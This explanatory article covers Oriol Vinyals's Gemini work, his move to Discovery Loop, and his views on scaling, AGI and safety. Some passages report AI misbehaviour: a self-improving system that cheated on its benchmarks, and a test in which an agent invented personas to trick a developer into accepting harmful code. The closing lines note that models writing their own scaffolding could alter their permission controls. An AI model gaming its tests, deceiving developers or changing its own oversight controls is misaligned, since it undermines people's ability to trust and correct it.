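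The leads said that experiments settled most technical questions. Researchers tried ideas at small scale and presented the results, and the leads might then suggest combining one promising idea with another. The leads also had to make good use of limited computing power for research. This suggests that a technical co-lead's main job was to judge which ideas deserved a larger trial, though the leads did not say who made the final decision when they disagreed.

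Vinyals told the others that evaluation had been surprisingly hard. Test questions can leak into the training data, which makes a model look better than it is, and a good score in a research paper may not match what users think of the product.

Hassabis ran the laboratory, including its scientific work, and Kavukcuoglu was its chief technology officer. Hassabis seems to have left much of Gemini to others. In an August 2026 memo in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he told staff that the models were "in good hands with Koray and the leads", and had been for a while. In Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, a person familiar with the laboratory also said that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis. AlphaStar had a similar split between research leads and managers.

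Gemini needed far more people, though. The contributor list of the first technical report, *Gemini* (2023), runs to hundreds of names, including Sanjay Ghemawat, who later founded Discovery Loop with Vinyals. These were the main releases while Vinyals was a co-lead:

| Model | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | One family of models for text, images, audio and video |
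| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | Much longer inputs, up to a million tokens |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | Image and audio output, more use of tools |
| Gemini 2.5 | March 2025 | Reasoning before answering |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Ahead of rival models for a short time |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Update to the larger model |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Coding and agents |

Google announced 3.5 Flash at I/O, its annual developer conference, together with Gemini Omni, which can generate and edit video. Vinyals said that objects in generated video used to disappear when they turned, and that training at scale on a wider mix of data had largely fixed this.

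### A difficult year

Gemini 3 had alarmed OpenAI enough that it declared its own "code red" in late 2025. But Google lost its lead, and by June 2026 its top models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese laboratories, according to Kahn.

Google had promised at I/O to release the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing in early August. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had not given coding enough priority. One of them traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT while its rivals improved at coding. Google admitted it needed to do better in coding and agents.

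Vinyals was one of the three technical leads during that period, so he probably had some part in the decisions. But the engineers blamed the company as a whole, and their account does not show what he recommended.

Several well-known researchers left that year. Silver, Vinyals's partner on AlphaStar, had already left to start Ineffable Intelligence. In June Shazeer left for OpenAI, and within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday. When Kahn wrote about the departures of Shazeer and Jumper, neither had publicly explained his decision. Kahn doubted that money was the main reason, since both were already very well paid.

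Staff gave Nolan several explanations for the wider exodus: aggressive recruitment, frustration at falling behind, the chance to join OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, and burnout. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google replied that people often move between technology companies.

### The departure on 5 August

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo on 5 August that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu would take charge of the laboratory, including Gemini. Pichai also wrote that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Ghemawat.

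Pichai did not mention Vinyals or Quoc Le in his memo, perhaps only because Dean and Ghemawat were the most senior of the four founders. The Next Web noticed the omission because the new company's website, which went live the same day, listed all four. It also pointed out that Google was losing both of its remaining Gemini co-leads on the day it named the executive who would build Gemini 4.

iSabadell.cat's *El sabadellenc Oriol Vinyals deixa l’IA de Google per cofundar una empresa* (2026), a report from Vinyals's home town, describes him as a former Gemini co-lead who was by then vice-president of research. But his profile on X still called him "Gemini co-lead" on the day he left, so he had probably kept that position.

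Vinyals explained his decision in a short post on X. He wrote that a quick email exchange with Dean had brought him to Google 13 years earlier, and that Dean was now "challenging me to take the next leap". He said he was excited to build Discovery Loop.

Dean has said more, though he was speaking about his own choice. Axios reports that he told *The New York Times* the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. At a Stanford event the same week, he said a small company could concentrate on one goal without the distractions of a large organisation. Liu (2026), in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that cloud computing now lets a small, well-funded team rent the kind of computing power that only companies like Google used to have.

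Vinyals may agree with all of this, but Dean's reasons are not evidence of Vinyals's own. The explanations that reporters collected from other staff are even weaker evidence. Some people may have left for OpenAI or Anthropic because they wanted shares in those companies, but Vinyals joined a startup with no staff and no office. The Next Web reported that the founders had come up with the idea only weeks before, around the time of Shazeer's exit and the delays to 3.5 Pro. Google's troubles may have made it easier to leave, but the timing alone is not enough to show that they did.

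Google does not seem to have pushed the founders out. Liu cites unnamed sources who said Pichai had met Dean and others several times to try to persuade them to stay. Google also said the changes involving Hassabis and Dean were unconnected, though they were announced together.

### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Dean is its chief executive. Google is a founding investor and supplies cloud computing, and the two companies planned to work together on infrastructure for machine learning. Unlike Shazeer and Jumper, Vinyals did not leave Google for one of its main rivals.

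Discovery Loop wants to automate the cycle of experimentation, according to its website. A researcher now proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the test, studies the result and decides what to try next. The founders want AI systems to run thousands of these cycles in parallel. They plan to begin with machine-learning research and use the results to improve their own technology. Later they hope to work on problems such as developing better medicines and cheaper solar energy.

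People at Google were already discussing the idea. In the May conversation about Gemini, Dean predicted that within a year AI models would generate significant parts of new models, with researchers guiding them.

Machine learning is a sensible place to start because a computer can run the experiments and measure the results without a physical laboratory. Another startup, Recursive Superintelligence, had reported early evidence in June that such loops can work. According to Kahn, its system achieved the best results on three tests of AI development and cut processing time by 18% across 235 small programming tasks. But it also found ways to cheat on the tests, so the company had to change its scoring. Discovery Loop could have the same trouble because it plans to work on any problem "with measurable outcomes", and an automated system may learn to improve the measurement instead of what it is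 supposed to measure.

Coming up with new ideas may be another difficulty. According to Liu, Le admitted that current models are not very good at proposing original experiments that are worth trying. At first, people and AI will come up with the ideas together.

On 2 December 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. Alphabet also invested, as did more than 200 individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote the distillation paper with Vinyals and Dean. In the announcement, *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) wrote that the company had 43 people and had built its own systems for storing code, scheduling experiments and writing software with agents. It had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and begun to share early results with a small group of companies.

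These figures show that the company can raise money and run experiments, but not yet how well its method works. Dean did not say how many of the 5,000 loops led to an improvement. He also wrote that the team's productivity per person was at least ten times what its members had seen elsewhere, based on "various metrics" that he did not name. The company did not disclose a valuation and has given few details of what it will sell, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

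### Gemini after Vinyals

Google released Gemini 4 models in October and November 2026, with Kavukcuoglu in charge. He had helped to direct Gemini long before his promotion. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 by early August, so Vinyals may have contributed to these models before he left, but there is no public breakdown of who did what.

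## What has he said about scaling, the path to AGI and safety?

In 2022 Vinyals said AI needed scaling and probably a couple of breakthroughs. He sounded more doubtful about scaling in late 2024 and much more confident a year later. He had earlier expected human-level AI in his lifetime, and in May 2026 he suggested that AGI might in some sense already exist. He has talked less about safety, mainly in a July 2022 interview, before ChatGPT came out.

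### Scaling

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2022, Vinyals recalled that when Sutskever presented the sequence-to-sequence paper in 2014, he told the audience that a large network and enough labelled examples would solve basically any problem. They had rehearsed the talk in a hotel room, and Vinyals said the original version was even more controversial. He thought Sutskever's deep belief in larger networks had paid off.

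Vinyals was more cautious. Fridman asked him about "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have always eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. He named two such general methods, learning and search (trying many possible solutions and keeping the best). Vinyals agreed that scale was necessary but said it was "possibly not sufficient".

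He was less sure about search. A Go program can abandon a line of play that looks likely to lose, but many tasks have no such clear score. He acknowledged one recent success, AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that tackled programming contest problems by generating a huge number of candidate programs and filtering them.

Vinyals also thought that a shortage of computing power had led Bahdanau's group in Montreal to come up with attention, one of the field's main advances. His own team at Google had eight graphics processors for its translation work, which was a lot at the time, and the Montreal group had less computing power. He said companies with huge computers should run the experiments that only they can run, but the field should also support researchers without such computers.

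Vinyals also discussed *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a survey he had co-written. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance, but performance jumps once models reach a certain size. These jumps make it harder for laboratories to use small models to predict how large ones will behave. He suspected that progress might look smoother if researchers could measure each part of a task separately.

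Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model must get all of them right.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily at the steps, but its score on the whole problem stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a detailed case that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. A person who needs the whole answer will still notice a jump.

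By December 2024, around the launch of Gemini 2.0, Vinyals was stressing the limits of scale. The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift* reports that on a DeepMind podcast he compared scaling to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make a massive difference but after seven hours another ten make none.

The Chinchilla formula has the same property. Its estimated exponent for model size is 0.34, so halving the part of the error that comes from limited model size requires a model about 7.7 times as large. Halving it again requires a model about 59 times as large as the original.

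Vinyals said data was getting scarce too. DeepMind was experimenting with synthetic data, which models or other programs generate. He also thought researchers had barely used video, and that a network might learn a good deal of physics from it even without words.

Sutskever made a more sweeping argument that same month, when he accepted the NeurIPS award for the sequence-to-sequence paper. He said that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He suggested agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible ways forward.

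The two men's views sounded similar. But when Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Vinyals wrote on X that the secret behind the model was better pre-training and post-training. He rejected the popular belief that scaling was over, which he said they had discussed in the NeurIPS talk. He wrote that the improvement in pre-training since Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "No walls in sight!" He called post-training "a total greenfield" with lots of room for better algorithms.

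This was a launch-day post by one of the people responsible for the model. Gemini 3 briefly led its rivals, so the improvement was real. But Google did not publish the model's size, its training data or the amount of computing used to train it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. A laboratory can also get more out of the data it already has, so a big gain in pre-training does not refute Sutskever's point that the supply of data is finite. The gain also does not contradict what Vinyals had said a year earlier about making models bigger.

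A week later, Sutskever said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that training at a hundred times the current scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI could do. He also argued that models did far better on benchmarks than in real use, which suggested that they generalised poorly.

Vinyals was more optimistic about generalisation. He said that training on narrow subjects such as mathematics and code generalises surprisingly well, according to the show notes' summary of *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, an Unsupervised Learning podcast episode released on 22 May 2026. But he shared some of Sutskever's concern about benchmarks. In the Gemini leads' conversation that month, he called evaluation "incredibly hard" and thought researchers had underestimated the problem. If test scores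 are unreliable, it is harder to judge how much scaling has achieved.

In 2026, his strongest example of the effect of scale was the improvement in generated video. Researchers once had to plan by hand how to keep a scene consistent. According to The Transcript Desk, he said that a few years earlier he would have thought it almost impossible for training at scale to replace that planning. Kavukcuoglu had just mentioned Vinyals's extensive work on world models, which supports attributing the remark to Vinyals.

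He told Unsupervised Learning that reinforcement learning for language models still faced a shortage of data that game-playing systems never had. AlphaStar could always play another game and learn from whether it won. A language model needs a supply of useful tasks and a reliable way to judge its answers, and both are hard to produce for something like a business plan.

### The path to AGI

When Gato came out in May 2022, Vinyals posted that it was the beginning and not the end. Two months later, he explained to Fridman that Gato was small and usually did worse than the specialist systems it had learned from. He hoped that reading about Atari games would help a larger version play them, which had not happened yet.

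He also suggested two ways to help it make the connection. Gato stored "up" in an Atari game as an arbitrary number, unrelated to the English word. A later system could use the word itself and draw on what it had learned about language. Researchers could also tell the model in words which game it was about to play.

Vinyals mentioned other limitations of all language models at the time. Their working memory held only about 2,000 words. They were "passive observers" of their training data, and their weights stopped changing when training ended, so they learned nothing lasting from conversations. Laboratories also threw away the old weights every few months and trained a new model from scratch, whereas evolution builds on what came before. He wanted benchmarks for memory that builds up over a lifetime, because he considered it critical to be able to measure progress.

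Gemini 1.5 largely fixed the first problem in 2024 with a limit of a million tokens, which is roughly 700,000 words, or 350 times the figure he had given Fridman. Getting models to retain what they learn from experience proved harder, and in May 2026 the Gemini leads were still hoping to add this ability.

Fridman also asked when a network stops being a tool and becomes a being. Vinyals considered a model an agent if it could act in an environment, see what happened and act again. He thought the ability to act was probably necessary for something to be "more alive", but not sufficient.

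Vinyals was "definitely convinced" that AI would reach human level in his lifetime. He thought it could also go far beyond that but was less sure, because while imitating people can bring a system up to their level, surpassing them takes reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. A Go program gets a reward for winning, but he did not know how to define one for being generally more intelligent than people.

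That December he told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that his generation would see AI match or surpass human intelligence. AI that only matched human intelligence would fulfil this prediction, though it sounds bolder than what he said in the Fridman interview.

In 2024 he questioned whether AGI was a useful milestone. He gave a keynote that year at a workshop called "How Far Are We From AGI", according to ICLR's *Keynote talk* (2024). In August, he said on No Priors' *Google DeepMind's Vision for AI, Search and Gemini* (2024) that he was "not sure it matters that we achieved AGI", which he called the contrarian view. He expected models to do some things and not others. A model might write excellent code but fail to plan a trip, and declaring whether it had reached AGI would not help anyone decide what to use it for.

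On the DeepMind podcast in December 2024, he was still willing to say that AGI was "getting pretty close". He said that if someone had given him a current model five or ten years earlier and told him it came from a secret laboratory, he would have concluded that AGI had arrived or was very near. People who work with a model every day notice its faults, such as making things up, but he was taking a broader view.

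This thought experiment illustrates how quickly expectations rise, but it is weaker evidence about AGI because a first impression can be wrong. Vinyals himself had told Fridman that people tend to find something more magical when they don't know how it works.

In the same podcast he compared language models to a computer's CPU, which can calculate but is not much use without storage, a screen and a connection to other machines. He wanted to give models a "digital body" that would let them act, for example by using a web browser or running code. He said such an agent could in principle do anything a person can do in a browser. The Decoder adds that DeepMind was also working on planning, reasoning and several kinds of memory.

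He expected superintelligence to appear first in areas of science with clear measures of success. His example was AlphaFold, which he considered superhuman at predicting protein structures, though it could do nothing else. This fits his earlier point about rewards, since researchers can compare a predicted structure with a measured one. He also gave a TED talk on science, *The dilemma of AI-driven science*, which iSabadell.cat included in its report on his departure from Google.

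By May 2026 he had more specific ideas about what to build. On Unsupervised Learning he discussed scaffolding, the software around a model that chooses what information to give it, connects it to tools and divides long jobs into steps. Engineers write most of this software by hand, but Vinyals expected models to write it eventually. This applies the bitter lesson to agents, because a general system would replace parts that people had designed. He thought developers should improve the model and its scaffolding together until models could write the scaffolding.

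The episode also covered world models, which learn how a scene will change over time and in response to actions. A robot with a good world model could try out several ways of lifting a cup in simulation before moving its arm. Google was betting on world models as a path to AGI, and Vinyals was not alone there in favouring them. Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity* quotes Hassabis as saying that an AGI "is going to have to understand the physical world". World models also give laboratories a use for the video that Vinyals called untapped in 2024. Kavukcuoglu told the other Gemini leads that he hoped better understanding of text would improve a model's grasp of the physical world.

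Vinyals had become more practical about memory since 2022. He now preferred to let a model keep notes in something like a file system and look them up when needed. He thought changing the weights as the model learns was less practical for a service with a great many users. If every user's conversations changed the weights, Google would have to store and run a separate version of Gemini for each person.

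Sutton disagrees with much of this approach. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far too complex for a model to learn once and for all, so an agent must keep learning from its own experience. The usual objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge, but Sutton calls this "totally curable". He and Javed also call synthetic data, which Vinyals had said DeepMind was trying, "a big mistake".

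Files work well for facts, such as a user's allergies or the layout of a company's code. They seem less suited to skills, since few people learn to play the violin by reading their own notes. Vinyals has the stronger argument on cost for now, but Sutton's approach is closer to what Vinyals said in 2022 was missing.

Vinyals also told Unsupervised Learning that AGI "in some meaningful sense may already be here", in the words of the show notes, though the standard for it keeps changing. Hassabis was more reserved the same month in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), calling current agents a "practice run" for AGI. They may have been using different definitions. Vinyals's remark fits his 2024 view that the label matters less than what a model can do.

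### Safety

Fridman interviewed Vinyals in 2022, weeks after a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Fridman asked whether he had ever suspected this of a system, and Vinyals replied, "Absolutely never". He had learned some biology through AlphaFold, and he thought living things were orders of magnitude more complex than a neural network. He did not think AI would need consciousness to be very intelligent, and he said nobody should tell other people how to feel about these systems.

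He was more concerned that people would misunderstand the technology. He expected millions of them to be using language models in products soon, and he wanted them to know roughly how the models work and what is safe. Otherwise, he said, they would not use the technology properly. He welcomed the growing number of conference workshops on safety and ethics, and the groups at DeepMind and elsewhere that brought in experts from other fields. He did not believe it was too late for this work, and he did not mind if it had started too early.

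Earlier in the interview, on the technical side of safety, he said researchers were trying to train a function that judges whether a statement is true, so they could reward a model for being truthful. He called this "quite critical". It is also difficult, because a model may learn to earn the reward without being right.

Fridman asked whether he was afraid of a world with billions of intelligent agents. Vinyals worried that people already strain the planet's resources and that digital systems use energy too, so he thought there should perhaps be a limit on the number of such systems. Asked later whether humans or robots would be more numerous in a future among the stars, he said he would not be happy with more than one AI per person. He said he was building AGI to make people more powerful, and he was most excited about giving knowledge to those who lack access to it.

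That limit is hard to apply to today's agents because one person can start fifty of them and shut them down an hour later. Discovery Loop, which has a few dozen people, plans to run thousands of experiments at once. But Vinyals was speaking about a distant future with robots on other planets, so this plan does not show that he has changed his mind.

His later interviews concentrated on what models can do. The published chapter lists for No Priors and Unsupervised Learning include no chapter on safety or regulation, though Unsupervised Learning has one on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In the Gemini leads' conversation, Dean and Kavukcuoglu predicted that models would soon help to improve Gemini, and the group moved on without discussing the risks. The conversation was part of a product launch, where people don't usually discuss risks.

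Hassabis told Axios that month that safety work "needs to be accelerated" and that he was discussing possible measures with the heads of other leading laboratories. He also said that all those laboratories were "quite focused" on self-improvement. Vinyals may or may not share these views.

The agents that Vinyals was working on make the question more pressing. On 4 August 2026, the day before he left Google, Britain's AI Security Institute described a test in which an Anthropic agent had invented false personas and tried to trick a real developer into accepting harmful code. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the test was unusually permissive and that there was no known harm. Scaffolding often controls which files an agent can change and when it must ask a person for permission. If models write their own scaffolding, as Vinyals expects,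 developers will have to prevent them from changing those controls.
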